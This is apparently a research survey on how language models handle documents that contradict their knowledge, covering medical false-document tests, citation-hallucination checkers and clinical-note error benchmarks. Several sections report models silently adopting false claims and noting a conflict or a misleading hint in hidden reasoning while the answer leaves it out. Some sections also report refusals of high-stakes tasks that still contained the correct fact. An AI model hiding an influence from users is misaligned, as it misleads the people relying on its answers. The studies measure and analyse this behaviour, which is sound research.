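Finally, the researchers put each document, unchanged, into a low-stakes or high-stakes request. The low-stakes request asks for help expanding personal study notes on chest injuries. The high-stakes one asks for help updating an emergency department's resuscitation protocol. They call a task high-stakes when a particular audience will receive the result through an institution or profession and rely on it as having been vetted.

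The request doesn't include the exam question, which weakens the link between the knowledge check and the task. The excerpt of the LinkedIn post that Luo and colleagues print mentions shock and swollen neck veins, but not the normal breath sounds or inaudible heart sounds. Without those details, the description also fits air trapped under pressure around a lung, which doctors do treat by releasing pressure from the chest. A model could therefore know the answer to the exam question and still have little reason to object to the post.

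### Six things to score

Claude Opus 4.8 judged each response on six yes-or-no measures. It received the original question and the answer that the document supports, but no information about whether that answer was true.

| Behavior | What counts | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The model produces what the user asked for, with or without caveats | always |
| Conflict detection | It explicitly describes a tension between the document's central claim and its own knowledge | always |
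| Correction | It says the central claim should be changed and offers a better-supported one | only if it complies |
| Attribution explicitness | The reader can tell which claims come from the document and which from the model | only if it complies |
| Reader agency preservation | The reader gets enough information to check or dispute the central claim | only if it complies |
| Proposing an alternative | It suggests a concrete alternative to the task it declined | only if it refuses |

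This is a stricter form of detection than RGB's because a complaint about a side detail doesn't count. As in RGB, a silent correction counts as neither detection nor correction.

### Mentioning the conflict and adopting the error anyway

Before the tasks, the team ran a simpler experiment in which the models read a medium-format article and answered the original multiple-choice question. The models had to write a justification of two to four sentences, then the letter of their answer. The team also added items from FaithEval, this time counting the true answer as correct, and from ConflictQA, an older benchmark of passages that contradict what a model learned in training.

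Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the justifications mentioned it. The models chose the false answer most of the time on every dataset except FaithEval. The psychology articles misled them most often and had the fewest mentions of a conflict. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept the right answer most often, and GPT-5.4 mentioned the conflict far more often than the other four models.

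In all five models, responses that mentioned the conflict were more likely to keep the right answer. This may be because a model that has learned a fact well is more likely both to mention the conflict and to resist the document. Writing about the conflict could also have influenced the choice, because the justification comes before the letter. Asking for the letter first would help separate the two explanations.

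Luo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of wrong answer. In *silent adoption*, the model recommends thoracentesis as if nothing contradicted it. In *flagged adoption*, it might write that the inaudible heart sounds suggest a problem around the heart, but then choose thoracentesis because the article recommends it. A flagged answer is just as wrong, but it gives the user a reason to check it. Silent adoption was more common, and flagged adoption was most visible in Gemini and Qwen.

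Asking a model to compare a passage with what it knows doesn't always stop it from silently adopting a false answer. Lai and Huang took 31 questions that o4-mini had answered correctly on its own but wrongly with the checking prompt. They asked it to state what it knew, assess whether the passage agreed, and then answer. In 27 of the 31 cases, it adopted the false answer without mentioning its earlier answer or any conflict.

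### Conflicts that appear only in the reasoning

Models sometimes note the conflict in their reasoning but don't mention it to the user. In the multiple-choice experiment, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned it substantially more often in their reasoning than in the justification they gave the user, while Claude mentioned it far more often in the justification. The detection rate therefore depends on which text the judge reads. A rate that counts a mention in either place overstates how often the user was warned, because chat products often hide the reasoning.

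Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, found a similar gap in 12 open-weight reasoning models. Young added misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, to exam questions and examined the 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of misled cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
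| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share of "reasoning only" cases ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. The share also depended on the hint. The models' answers often cited the professor but seldom mentioned that the models had followed an earlier answer.

Young detected mentions by searching for keywords such as "expert", "source" or "pattern". Reasoning often runs to thousands of words, so it is far more likely to contain a keyword by accident, and the true gap between reasoning and answers may be smaller. A model can also mention a hint without recognizing that it is false. The study supports the narrower point that an answer can leave out an influence that is visible in the reasoning.

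*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares the explanations that models gave for opposite answers to the same question. In one case, a false source described the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the claim under one prompt and rejected it under another, but it gave the same facts about his comet and guitar teaching both times. Across 71 such pairs, the explanations were almost as similar (0.784, where 1 is identical) as when the model gave the same answer twice (0.817).

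When the answer changed, the hidden reasoning differed more than the explanations did, but this result came mainly from Gemini's 13 pairs. Claude showed no such gap in 7 pairs. These samples are very small, but they are consistent with the difference between Gemini and Claude that Luo and colleagues found.

Work on the internals of small models suggests that they choose a source and disclose a conflict through partly separate processes. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave Qwen 0.8B two documents with incompatible answers and told it to describe any disagreement before answering, which it did only 35.3% of the time. A signal in the model's thirteenth layer, strongest as it wrote the answer, showed which document it was following, and changing that signal could switch the answer to the other document. The signal that best indicated whether the model would disclose the conflict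 came from the seventeenth layer, before the response began.

When the researchers strengthened the disclosure signal in 109 cases where Qwen had ignored the instruction, it mentioned the conflict in up to 29. Adding a second adjustment that discouraged Qwen from settling on one side raised this to 46. Both answers were in the prompt, so the experiment can't show that the same separation exists when a document contradicts a model's prior knowledge. The Qwen model is also far smaller than the five at Faculty AI.

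### Plausible errors get fewer warnings

In the task experiment, the plausibility of the false document strongly affected whether models disclosed the conflict. All five models rated each medium-format document from 0 (scientifically impossible) to 3 (already true), and the document's score was the rounded average of their ratings. On high-stakes tasks, detection fell from nearly all responses for the least plausible documents to about 25% for the most plausible, and every model showed the decline. Compliance rose from about 80% to nearly 100%, almost entirely because Claude Sonnet 5 stopped refusing.

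ClashEval found that models follow larger errors less often, and here models are also more likely to warn the user about larger errors. The errors they leave unmentioned tend to be smaller ones, which a user is least likely to catch without help.

This result is partly circular because the models rated the documents themselves, and both the rating and the detection rate depend on whether a model recognizes the error. If a false document scored 3, the models on average mistook it for established knowledge, so it is unsurprising that they seldom objected to it. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted each model's behavior against its own ratings, but that comparison has the same problem. Ratings from medical or economic experts would avoid it.

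These ratings also show a limit of the knowledge check. Every model had picked the right answer at least 80% of the time, yet together they rated some documents that contradicted it as true. Recognizing a fact in a list of options didn't ensure that a model would recognize its denial in a well-written article. Some models also rated a document as fully plausible but raised a conflict when asked to use it.

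Language models don't always warn users when a document is implausible. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatment in reports of real medical trials with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object or a toxic substance. The nine models they tested generally accepted the results and gave confident answers without caveats. Even when prompted to be skeptical, no model increased its share of "uncertain" answers by more than 13 percentage points on average.

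The models' reasoning sometimes showed doubt, but they often explained the oddity away. One suggested that "SIM card" might refer to a flat, absorbable material. The results may differ from Faculty AI's partly because the question asked what the supplied studies showed, which a model can answer correctly without believing that SIM cards work as a treatment. The nine models were also mostly older or smaller.

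### How refusals change the correction rate

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 both reacted to false documents more than the other models, but in different ways. GPT-5.4 usually carried out the task and had the highest correction rate when it did. Sonnet refused high-stakes tasks more often than any other model, and when it complied, it was less likely to mention a conflict.

A correction rate can make these two strategies look very different in quality. Luo and colleagues mark correction as false for every refusal, even if the refusal contains the right fact. Suppose two models each receive 100 false documents:

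| | Model that complies | Model that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks carried out | 95 | 40 |
| Corrections in those tasks | 57 | 8 |
| Refusals | 5 | 60 |
| Refusals that give the right fact | 3 | 45 |
| **Correction rate, tasks carried out** | 60% | 20% |
| **Correction rate, all documents, refusals count as failures** | 57% | 8% |
| **Correction rate, all documents, right facts in refusals count** | 60% | 53% |

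The model that complies is seven times better on the second measure, but the two models are close on the third. The third measure is closest to what the user learns about the fact, though a user who needed the finished protocol would still prefer the first model.

Dividing only by completed tasks can also understate how well a model spots errors. If a model refuses whenever it spots an error, the errors in the tasks it completes will mainly be ones it missed. Its correction rate on those tasks will be low even if it spots errors very well. This may explain why Sonnet seldom mentioned a conflict when it complied.

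The researchers read 74 refusals by hand, and only 9 gave no output or reasoning. About 44 objected to clinical inaccuracy. Some offered a corrected version or a choice of next steps, and others made the key correction and drafted a revised text in the same response. The scoring rules do not count a refusal toward the correction rate, even if it includes a corrected draft.

The conflict detection rate does include refusals, so the two rates cover different sets of responses. Dividing one by the other wouldn't give the share of detected errors that the model corrected.

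### Stakes and format

Luo and colleagues argue that a risk-sensitive model should comply less and warn more when a task has higher stakes, when the false document looks more credible, and when the subject is health rather than economics. No model did so in every comparison, though GPT-5.4 and Qwen came closest.

Only GPT-5.4 and Sonnet complied less often when the stakes were high. The rate of conflict detection barely changed with the stakes, so models were about as likely to warn someone writing private notes as someone writing a hospital protocol. When GPT-5.4 and Qwen refused, they proposed an alternative much more often if the stakes were high.

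Whether detection should rise with the stakes is debatable. A warning takes only a sentence, and a student would want one too. A model that reported every error in both settings would fail this part of the standard because its detection rate would not increase, while one that ignored most errors in private notes could pass. The detection rate in high-stakes tasks matters more than the difference between settings. Refusing inconveniences the user more than a warning does, so the case for varying compliance with the stakes is stronger.

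The format mainly affected Sonnet, which complied less as documents became more detailed and authoritative. The other models complied with most requests in every format. Across models, attribution was less clear in the more formal documents, which made it harder for readers to tell the document's claims from the model's additions. The documents also differ in length, so comparing formats doesn't isolate the effect of authority. The false LinkedIn post on the stab wound has 120 words and the medium article has 581, and a longer document gives a model more claims to question as well as more arguments to accept.

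Zhou and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the attributed source, because they add only one false sentence. Sentences presented as a guideline or other official document overturned 69.5% of right answers, plain statements 65.2%, and sentences presented as the patient's own belief 18.5%. Compared with a plain statement, attributing the sentence to an official source raised the rate by only about 4 points, while attributing it to the patient lowered the rate by about 47 points.

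### Conflicts reported in correct documents

The matching documents built from correct answers serve as a control that RGB lacks. Models complied much more often with these documents and reported far fewer conflicts, so most of their warnings were responses to the false claims. But they sometimes reported conflicts with correct documents.

Luo and colleagues suspect that the writing process introduced errors into some of these documents. The instructions required confident prose with data and citations and forbade hedging, which could easily turn a true claim into an exaggerated one. A model that objected to the exaggeration would be right, but its report would be counted as a false alarm. In other cases, the model may have objected to a sound claim. An expert would have to read the documents to determine how often each happened.

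The false-alarm rate matters most for the plausible errors, of which models detected about 25%. Sensitivity (d') for these errors would be about 1.0 if models also reported a conflict in 5% of equally plausible correct documents, but only about 0.2 if they did so in 20%.

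## False alarms in checking citations

The Faculty AI test could not show how often models object to correct documents, because nobody had confirmed that those documents were free of errors. References in scientific papers are easier to label, since public databases record which papers exist and who wrote them. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) asked models to pick out the false references in a mix of false and valid ones. Two of the models detected about 91% of the false references, but one wrongly flagged 16% of the valid ones and the other 70%.

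Conferences already screen papers this way. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, examined the 4,841 papers accepted by the NeurIPS 2025 conference and found fabricated references in 53 of them. ACL, a computational linguistics conference, found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 papers it had accepted for 2026. The automated checker at ICLR (2026), a machine learning conference, had a significant false alarm rate. For example, it would flag a real paper with a non-English title if the citation translated the title. At least three people reviewed each paper with a flagged reference before the organizers rejected any.

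### Valid and false references

The benchmark has 2,526 entries, of which 1,036 are valid and 1,490 are false. Each entry gives a paper's title, authors, year and conference or journal, and sometimes a DOI, a permanent identifier that links to the publication. Nearly all the valid entries describe papers from five machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2023, and each paper had to appear in at least two databases.

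The team made most of the false entries by altering valid ones. Language models wrote others, the researchers designed some by hand to evade checks, and 108 are real fabrications from published papers. There are 14 types of error, which the team sorts by how much work a person would need to find them:

- **One check is enough:** an invented DOI, a conference that doesn't exist, authors called "John Doe and Jane Smith", or a year in the future.
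- **Several details need comparing:** a real paper with another paper's authors or the wrong conference, or a real DOI that leads to a different paper.
- **The error is subtle:** a title that is off by a word or two, such as "Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need", or a realistic paper that someone made up entirely.

Twelve models each received one entry at a time, along with a list of the error types, and had to label the entry valid, hallucinated (made up) or uncertain. They had no search tools, so they could only compare the entry with what they already knew or spot obvious signs of fabrication, such as the name John Doe. They didn't have to supply the right reference, so the test has no correction rate.

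An audit of the original labels found that 52 entries labeled false described real papers. Many of these came from a language model that was supposed to invent references. The team corrected the labels, then had three models judge the 52 entries. The majority verdict was right for only a third of them, so a vote among models would have repeated most of the mistakes.

### Detection and false alarms together

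The main results come from 606 false and 513 valid entries. The table adds the sensitivity d' and the criterion c, calculated from the two published rates. It also includes one of several small models that the team tested separately.

| Model | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 1.58 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 2.34 | −0.15 |
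| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 2.37 | −0.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 1.21 | −0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 0.82 | −0.94 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.0% | 97.9% | 0.29 | −2.18 |

Qwen3-14B called almost every reference false, so it would look like the best checker in the table if the table left out the valid entries. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much better than DeepSeek at telling false references from valid ones, but it needed far more evidence before it flagged anything. Without the valid entries, DeepSeek would look almost twice as good as Gemini and as good as Sonnet.

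The detection rate depends on the mix of errors. GPT-5.1 caught every invented conference and every set of placeholder authors, but only 45% of the swapped author lists and 58% of the slightly altered titles. To catch the last two types, a model has to remember the particular paper precisely. The benchmark has roughly equal numbers of each type, but 40 of the 72 real fabrications the team classified were papers invented from scratch, which GPT-5.1 usually catches. It detected 89% of the 46 real fabrications in this part of the test.

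### Precision when false references are rare

More than half of the entries in this test are false, so even a careless checker is often right when it flags one. With that share of false entries, 87% of Sonnet's flags and about 60% of DeepSeek's would be correct. Most references a conference receives are valid, and Kim and colleagues use 2% false entries as a realistic figure.

Bayes' rule gives the precision for any prevalence. With D for the detection rate, F for the false alarm rate and p for the prevalence:

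precision = (D × p) ÷ (D × p + F × (1 − p))

The top of the fraction is the share of all references that are false and flagged. The bottom adds the share that are valid and flagged. For Sonnet at 2%, that is 0.01832 ÷ (0.01832 + 0.15778), or 10.4%. The same calculation for 10,000 references, 200 of them false, gives these counts:

| Model | False references caught | Valid references flagged | Precision |
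|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 490 | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 181 | 1,509 | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 183 | 1,578 | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 167 | 4,028 | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 182 | 6,880 | 2.6% |

A flag multiplies the odds that a reference is false, here 1 to 49 before the check, by D ÷ F. That ratio is 9.5 for Gemini, 5.7 for Sonnet and 1.3 for DeepSeek. A flag from DeepSeek is almost useless to a reviewer, because it raises the probability that a reference is false only from 2% to 2.6%.

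The model with the highest ratio of detection rate to false alarm rate has the highest precision at any prevalence, because prevalence changes every checker's odds by the same factor. A low false alarm rate alone doesn't ensure high precision. A program that only tests whether the DOI works had a false alarm rate of 4.3%, lower than any of the twelve models, but it caught only 21.8% of the false entries. If 2% of entries are false, its precision is 9.4%.

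Suppose a reviewer checks a paper with 50 references, one of them false. Sonnet would probably catch the false one but also flag about 8 valid ones. DeepSeek would flag 34 valid ones, so the reviewer might as well check the whole list. Gemini would flag only two or three valid ones but miss the false one about half the time.

The most precise model isn't necessarily the best choice. A conference with 10,000 submissions of 50 references each would have 500,000 references to check. If 2% of them were false, switching from Gemini to Sonnet would catch about 4,400 more false references and add about 54,000 false alarms, or about 12 for each additional catch. That may be acceptable if a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm in seconds, or if a fabrication in print would do serious harm. An author checking their own bibliography might also accept that many false alarms per catch.

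It would be indefensible to reject papers automatically because one of these models flagged a reference. If Gemini's false alarms were independent, it would flag at least one reference in 92% of papers whose 50 references were all correct. Kim and colleagues advise against automatic rejection because each flag is in effect an accusation against a named author.

Even 2% may be far too high an estimate of the share of references that are fabricated. GPTZero reported about 100 fabricated references at NeurIPS 2025. If the accepted papers averaged 50 references each, that is 0.04% of their references, and only about one in 400 of Sonnet's flags would be correct. The true rate may be higher, because GPTZero may have missed many fabrications and rejected papers may contain more. But Kim and colleagues also report that the prevalence they measured in real submissions was indistinguishable from zero.

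False alarms also affect some authors more than others. Averaged over 18 checkers and configurations, the false alarm rate was 44% for papers from the ICML conference, 36% for ICLR and 32% for NeurIPS, but 13% for AAAI and 9% for CVPR. None of the valid entries from the first three conferences has a DOI, while all of those from AAAI and CVPR do. The checkers seem to flag entries for lacking a DOI even when that is normal for the conference.

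### Papers newer than the training data

A model can't recognize a paper published after its *training cutoff*, the date its training data ends. If it treats unfamiliar papers as fabricated, it will call new work false. The team tested this with another 448 entries, of which 300 were valid references from 2024 and 2025 and 148 were false.

| Model | Detection, 2021–23 | Detection, 2024–25 | False alarms, 2021–23 | False alarms, 2024–25 | d', 2021–23 | d', 2024–25 |
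|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 84.4% | 10.0% | 59.5% | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 95.8% | 41.1% | 75.9% | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.1% | 81.8% | 12.7% | 12.0% | 1.92 | 2.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.2% | 71.6% | 7.2% | 7.3% | 2.14 | 2.02 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 34 percentage points more of the false references on the newer set, but it was worse at telling them from valid ones and flagged most entries. Without valid entries in the test, the higher detection rate would have looked like a great improvement.

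GPT-5.1, whose training data end in September 2024, flagged 56.2% of the valid papers from 2024 and 99.3% of those from 2025. GPT-5.4, whose training data end in August 2025, flagged 28.0% and 56.8% respectively. A later cutoff helps, but GPT-5.4 still flagged more than a quarter of the 2024 papers, which could have been in its training data.

The two Claude models performed about the same on old and new papers. Their figures here come from a run in May 2026, because the team compared old and new papers only within the same run. The earlier tables use a September run, in which Sonnet's detection rate on the older papers was 91.6%, compared with 78.1% in the May run, under the same model name and with the same prompt. The service behind the name had evidently changed between the runs, and this change affected the false alarm rates more than the age of the papers did.

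Both Claude models also have late training cutoffs, which Kim and colleagues estimate at no later than August 2025 for Sonnet and October 2025 for Opus. The team warns that the models may have memorized these entries, since they come from DBLP, a public bibliography that could be in the training data. If so, the low false alarm rate would reflect familiarity with the papers rather than good judgment about unfamiliar ones.

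The researchers gave the models the titles and years of 150 valid papers from 2024 and 2025 and asked who wrote them. Opus could name the authors for 29% of the papers and accepted 84% of the rest. Sonnet accepted 50% of the papers whose authors it couldn't name and was uncertain about another 24%. GPT-5.1 couldn't name the authors for any of the papers and flagged 92%. Opus's results suggest that it doesn't reject a paper merely because it can't recall the details. But a model may recognize a title without being able to list the authors, so memory could still explain much of the result.

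Neither model can reliably judge papers from 2026, which are newer than every model's training data. Sonnet flagged 95.7% of valid biomedical references from that year and Opus flagged 94.8%, compared with 9.9% and 12.5% of those from 2021–2023.

The models gave the date as the reason for 89% of their false alarms on the 2026 references, for example by stating that 2026 is in the future. The prompt partly encourages this by listing a future year as a type of error without giving today's date. Adding today's date might prevent many of these false alarms, though the models would still have no memory of the papers.

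### The cutoff reminder and abstention

A model that can't check a recent paper should answer "uncertain". The researchers tried reminding the models in the prompt that their training data have a cutoff, and telling them to answer "uncertain" if a citation could be newer than the cutoff or if they couldn't recall it confidently.

This assumes that a model has some idea of what it knows, but models are often wrong about their own cutoffs. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models about 1,713 news events and looked for the dates at which their accuracy dropped. Grok-4's accuracy fell in late 2024, but it reported a cutoff of November 2023. A model's knowledge can also decline in stages. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. A single cutoff date would be a poor guide to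 which papers such a model knows.

The reminder's effect varied widely across the four models tested with it. The false alarm rates here exclude entries on which a model abstained by answering "uncertain".

| Model | False alarms, no reminder | False alarms, reminder | Abstained, 2024–25 | Abstained, 2021–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9% | 0.0% | 94.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.9% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
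| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5% | 47.0% | 19.2% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.6% | 9.7% | 48.9% | 8.7% |

With the reminder, GPT-5.1 stopped raising false alarms, but it also gave far fewer verdicts. It judged only about 25 of the 448 recent entries, so it abstained on at least 275 of the 300 valid ones. If a person has to check every abstention, at least 92% of the valid references still need checking, which is more than without the reminder. Qwen3-235B's false alarm rate of zero is even less informative, because the model judged only one entry.

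Only Sonnet abstained selectively, on about half of the recent entries and fewer than a tenth of the older ones. Its false alarm rate on the entries it judged also halved. (Both of its rates come from a separate run in July.)

A score that leaves out abstentions therefore needs another figure beside it, the *coverage*, which is the share of entries that received a verdict. The effect can be large even for a good checker. The same research group wrote bibtex-updater, a program that looks references up in several databases and applies fixed rules, without a language model. It reached a verdict on 86% of the entries in the main test. There are three ways to score the rest:

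| Treatment of abstentions | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 99.2% | 5.6% |
| Counted as "valid" | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Counted as "false" | 98.7% | 14.0% |

The program correctly flagged the same 497 false entries in the first two rows, out of about 500 in the first and 606 in the second. The first row leaves out abstentions and shows how reliable the program's verdicts are. The second counts abstentions as "valid" and shows what a conference would catch if it ignored them. The third row is the relevant one if a reviewer follows up every abstention.

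Technical failures can also be mistaken for caution. In another part of the benchmark, 180 of DeepSeek-R1's 831 responses were errors from the service that ran the model, and the scoring program recorded them as "uncertain". Leaving out these errors gives a detection rate of 80.9%, and counting them as "valid" gives 64.4%.

### Prompt wording

The researchers also tested four versions of the prompt on 150 entries: the original, one without the list of error types, one that encouraged abstention, and a very short one. Compared with the original, the false alarm rate moved by up to 37 percentage points for GPT-5.1, 30 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 11 for Sonnet, and only 4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

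With the short prompt, GPT-5.1's false alarm rate fell from 58.0% to 21.2%, and its detection rate fell from 91.4% to 72.0%. Its sensitivity (d') rose only slightly, from 1.16 to 1.38, while its response criterion (c) rose from −0.78 to 0.11, so the model had mostly become more reluctant to flag references and only a little better at judging them. The 2026 rerun of RGB could not separate these two effects because it included no clean documents.

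An automated search for a better prompt had a similar result. It rewrote the instructions for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and tested them on entries it hadn't used in the rewriting. The false alarm rate fell from 46.8% to 22.4%, but the detection rate also fell, from 87.1% to 74.6%. With the original prompt, Opus detected 90.0% of the same false entries, with a false alarm rate of 20.5%.

### Looking references up

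Two models had higher detection rates when they could search databases, but also higher false alarm rates. When GPT-5.1 could make up to five searches per entry, its detection rate rose from 83.7% to 96.7% and its false alarm rate from 41.1% to 47.8%. When Sonnet could consult bibtex-updater, its detection rate rose from 78.1% to 99.0% and its false alarm rate from 12.7% to 43.1%.

The searches made both models better at telling false references from valid ones. Sonnet's d' rose from 1.92 to 2.50. But Sonnet also flagged references much more readily, which matters more when false references are rare. If 2% of references were false, its precision would fall from 11.2% to 4.5%.

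Kim and colleagues trace the problem to how the models combined the search results. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although every database lacks some real papers. To isolate this effect, the team matched titles against three databases without a language model. Flagging a reference if any database lacked its title gave a false alarm rate of 72.9%. Flagging it only if all three lacked the title reduced that rate to 4.9%, but the detection rate fell from 83.5% to 25.1%, because a reference with a real title but the wrong authors or conference still matches.

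A two-stage system avoided most of the trade-off. The bibtex-updater program first checked every entry for contradictions as well as missing papers, then passed only the undecided ones to Sonnet. Together they detected 99.0% of the false entries, with a false alarm rate of 3.7%. If 2% of entries were false, about one flag in three would be correct. The researchers treat these results as an upper bound because they developed the program alongside the benchmark. The benchmark also favors the system because it includes only valid entries that appear in at least two databases.

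### What counts as a false citation

Four of the benchmark's 14 error types involve mistakes in citing a real paper, though few people would call the paper invented. These are a wrong conference, a preprint presented as a conference paper, an incomplete author list, and a preprint with the wrong venue and year. They make up 139 of the 519 false entries in the held-out part of the benchmark.

Kim and colleagues rescored 20 checkers and configurations under different definitions. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, a single score that accounts for both false alarms and missed errors, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

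| Treatment of the four types | Two-stage system | bibtex-updater alone |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as false citations | 0.941 | 0.738 |
| Left out of the test | 0.936 | 0.845 |
| Counted as valid citations | 0.668 | 0.688 |

The two-stage system scores best of the 20 under the first definition, but bibtex-updater on its own scores best under the last. The system flags 99% of the references in these four types, and bibtex-updater flags 60%. If these references count as valid, the same verdicts become false alarms, and the false alarm rate rises from 5.8% to about 35% for the system and from 8.0% to about 24% for bibtex-updater.

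The line between the four types and the other ten is debatable. The paper describes the other ten as covering works that don't exist, but several of them also start from a real paper, including those with swapped authors or an invented DOI. Some of the "slightly altered" titles differ from the real ones only by a hyphen, an article or a British spelling. A checker gets credit for flagging "self supervised" in place of "self-supervised", though an author is unlikely to accept that as evidence of fabrication.

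Conferences define hallucinated references differently. According to Kim and colleagues, under ICML's 2026 instructions a reference counts as hallucinated only if nobody can find a document with a similar title, and swapped author lists and wrong venues are explicitly excluded. ICLR also counted references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". So flagging a real paper cited with the wrong authors could be correct under ICLR's definition but a false alarm under ICML's.

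## Errors in clinical notes

A wrong diagnosis in a patient's record is harder to check than a citation, which a reviewer can look up, because the reader has to judge the diagnosis against the rest of the note and general medical knowledge. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) cites a US survey in which one in five patients who read a clinical note reported a mistake, and 40% of them considered it serious. Like the citation test, the paper's benchmark tells a model to look for an error, but it also asks the model to supply the correct fact.

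### MEDEC's three steps

MEDEC has 3,848 short clinical texts. Each contains either no errors or one planted error, which can be a wrong diagnosis, treatment, drug, next step in the patient's care, or organism named as the cause of an infection.

Most of the texts (3,360) come from medical exam questions. Annotators wrote either the right answer or a wrong one into the patient's story. The other 488 are real notes from three University of Washington hospital systems, and medical students put errors into half of them. Each of these errors had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, so a careful reader might spot some of them without knowing the medical fact.

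The test set has 925 texts, of which 475 contain an error and 450 (48.6%) are clean. For each one, the model has to:

1. say whether the text contains an error
2. give the number of the sentence with the error
3. rewrite that sentence correctly

The MEDEC prompt states that the text is either correct or contains one error. *MEDIC* (2024), a set of clinical tests that reuses part of MEDEC, lists this one-error limit as a weakness.

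Two doctors did the same task on 569 of the texts. The correction score in the last column measures how closely a rewritten sentence resembles the reference answer, with a maximum of 1.

| Model or doctor | Right about whether there is an error | Right about the sentence | Correction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 65.6% | 0.280 |
| o1-mini | 69.1% | 59.7% | 0.619 |
| o1-preview | 67.5% | 61.4% | 0.698 |
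| GPT-4, with a worked example | 65.2% | 57.7% | 0.639 |
| Phi-3 | 52.8% | 24.4% | 0.294 |
| Doctor 1 | 79.6% | 65.9% | 0.453 |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6% | 66.8% | 0.712 |

A program that labeled every text error-free would still score 48.6% accuracy in both of the first two columns, because each column also gives credit for correctly reporting that a text has no error.

### Reporting an error and locating it

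Phi-3, a small model, correctly reported an error in 262 texts but pointed to the wrong sentence, which accounts for the gap between its first two scores. A yes-or-no test would have counted all 262 as detections.

Accuracy also combines missed errors with false alarms. For two of the models, Ben Abacha and colleagues report the share of errors caught for each type, and we can use those figures to separate the two:

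| Model | Errors reported | Errors located | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 95.2% (452 of 475) | 83.4% (396) | 61.8% (278 of 450) | 1.36 | −0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5% (297 of 475) | 53.7% (255) | 21.8% (98 of 450) | 1.10 | 0.23 |

Claude had higher accuracy because o1-preview reported errors far too readily, but o1-preview was better at telling faulty texts from clean ones. With a threshold midway between faulty and clean texts, o1-preview would classify about 75% of the texts correctly and Claude about 71%. When they correctly reported that a text had an error, both models usually found the right sentence (88% of the time for o1-preview and 86% for Claude).

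Some mistakes in locating the error are reasonable. One text describes a young man who collapsed while pitching in a baseball game. The stated diagnosis is aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve that usually causes a murmur, but the doctor heard none. According to the answer key, the diagnosis should be hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Claude kept the diagnosis and changed the examination finding so that the doctor did hear a murmur. Either change removes the contradiction, although the prompt is about errors of diagnosis and care, not examination findings.

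The doctors didn't always agree with the answer key either. In a text about a woman with fatigue and heartburn, the reference correction was to refer her for an endoscopy. One doctor called the text correct, and the other asked for HPV testing.

MEDEC doesn't test models separately on the facts needed to spot each error. For the exam-based texts, a tester could do this by asking the original exam question. Without that test, we can't tell how many of the 178 errors Claude missed were due to a lack of knowledge.

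o1-preview was right about 72.9% of the exam-based texts but only 57.6% of the private hospital notes, while Claude did better on the hospital notes (75.0%) than on the exam-based texts (67.5%). The researchers suggest familiarity as a reason for o1-preview's lower score on the hospital notes, since the exam questions are public and models may have seen them in training, but familiarity can't explain Claude's result.

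### Results from 2026

*BLUEmed* (You, Tran and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate checker and tests it on the first step alone, using the 597 exam-based texts in MEDEC's test set. Two copies of a model check each text, one with passages from the Mayo Clinic's health pages and the other with passages from WebMD. If they disagree, each responds to the other's argument. A third copy then decides, and fixed rules overturn poorly supported reports of error.

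The table compares this system with two simpler ones. All three run on GPT-4o with a few solved examples in the prompt. The false alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and detection rates.

| System | Errors reported | False alarms | Accuracy | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with WebMD passages | 30% | 9% | 59.0% | 0.8 |
| Debate without passages | 80% | 70% | 55.9% | 0.3 |
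| BLUEmed | 64% | 25% | 69.1% | 1.0 |

The debate without passages had the highest detection rate but was by far the worst at telling faulty texts from clean ones. BLUEmed was the best of the three, but o1-preview had already scored 72.9% on the same texts in 2024 with a single prompt. With GPT-5.2, a newer model, BLUEmed reached only 61.5%. The team chose GPT-4o as the default, so the prompts and rules may suit it better.

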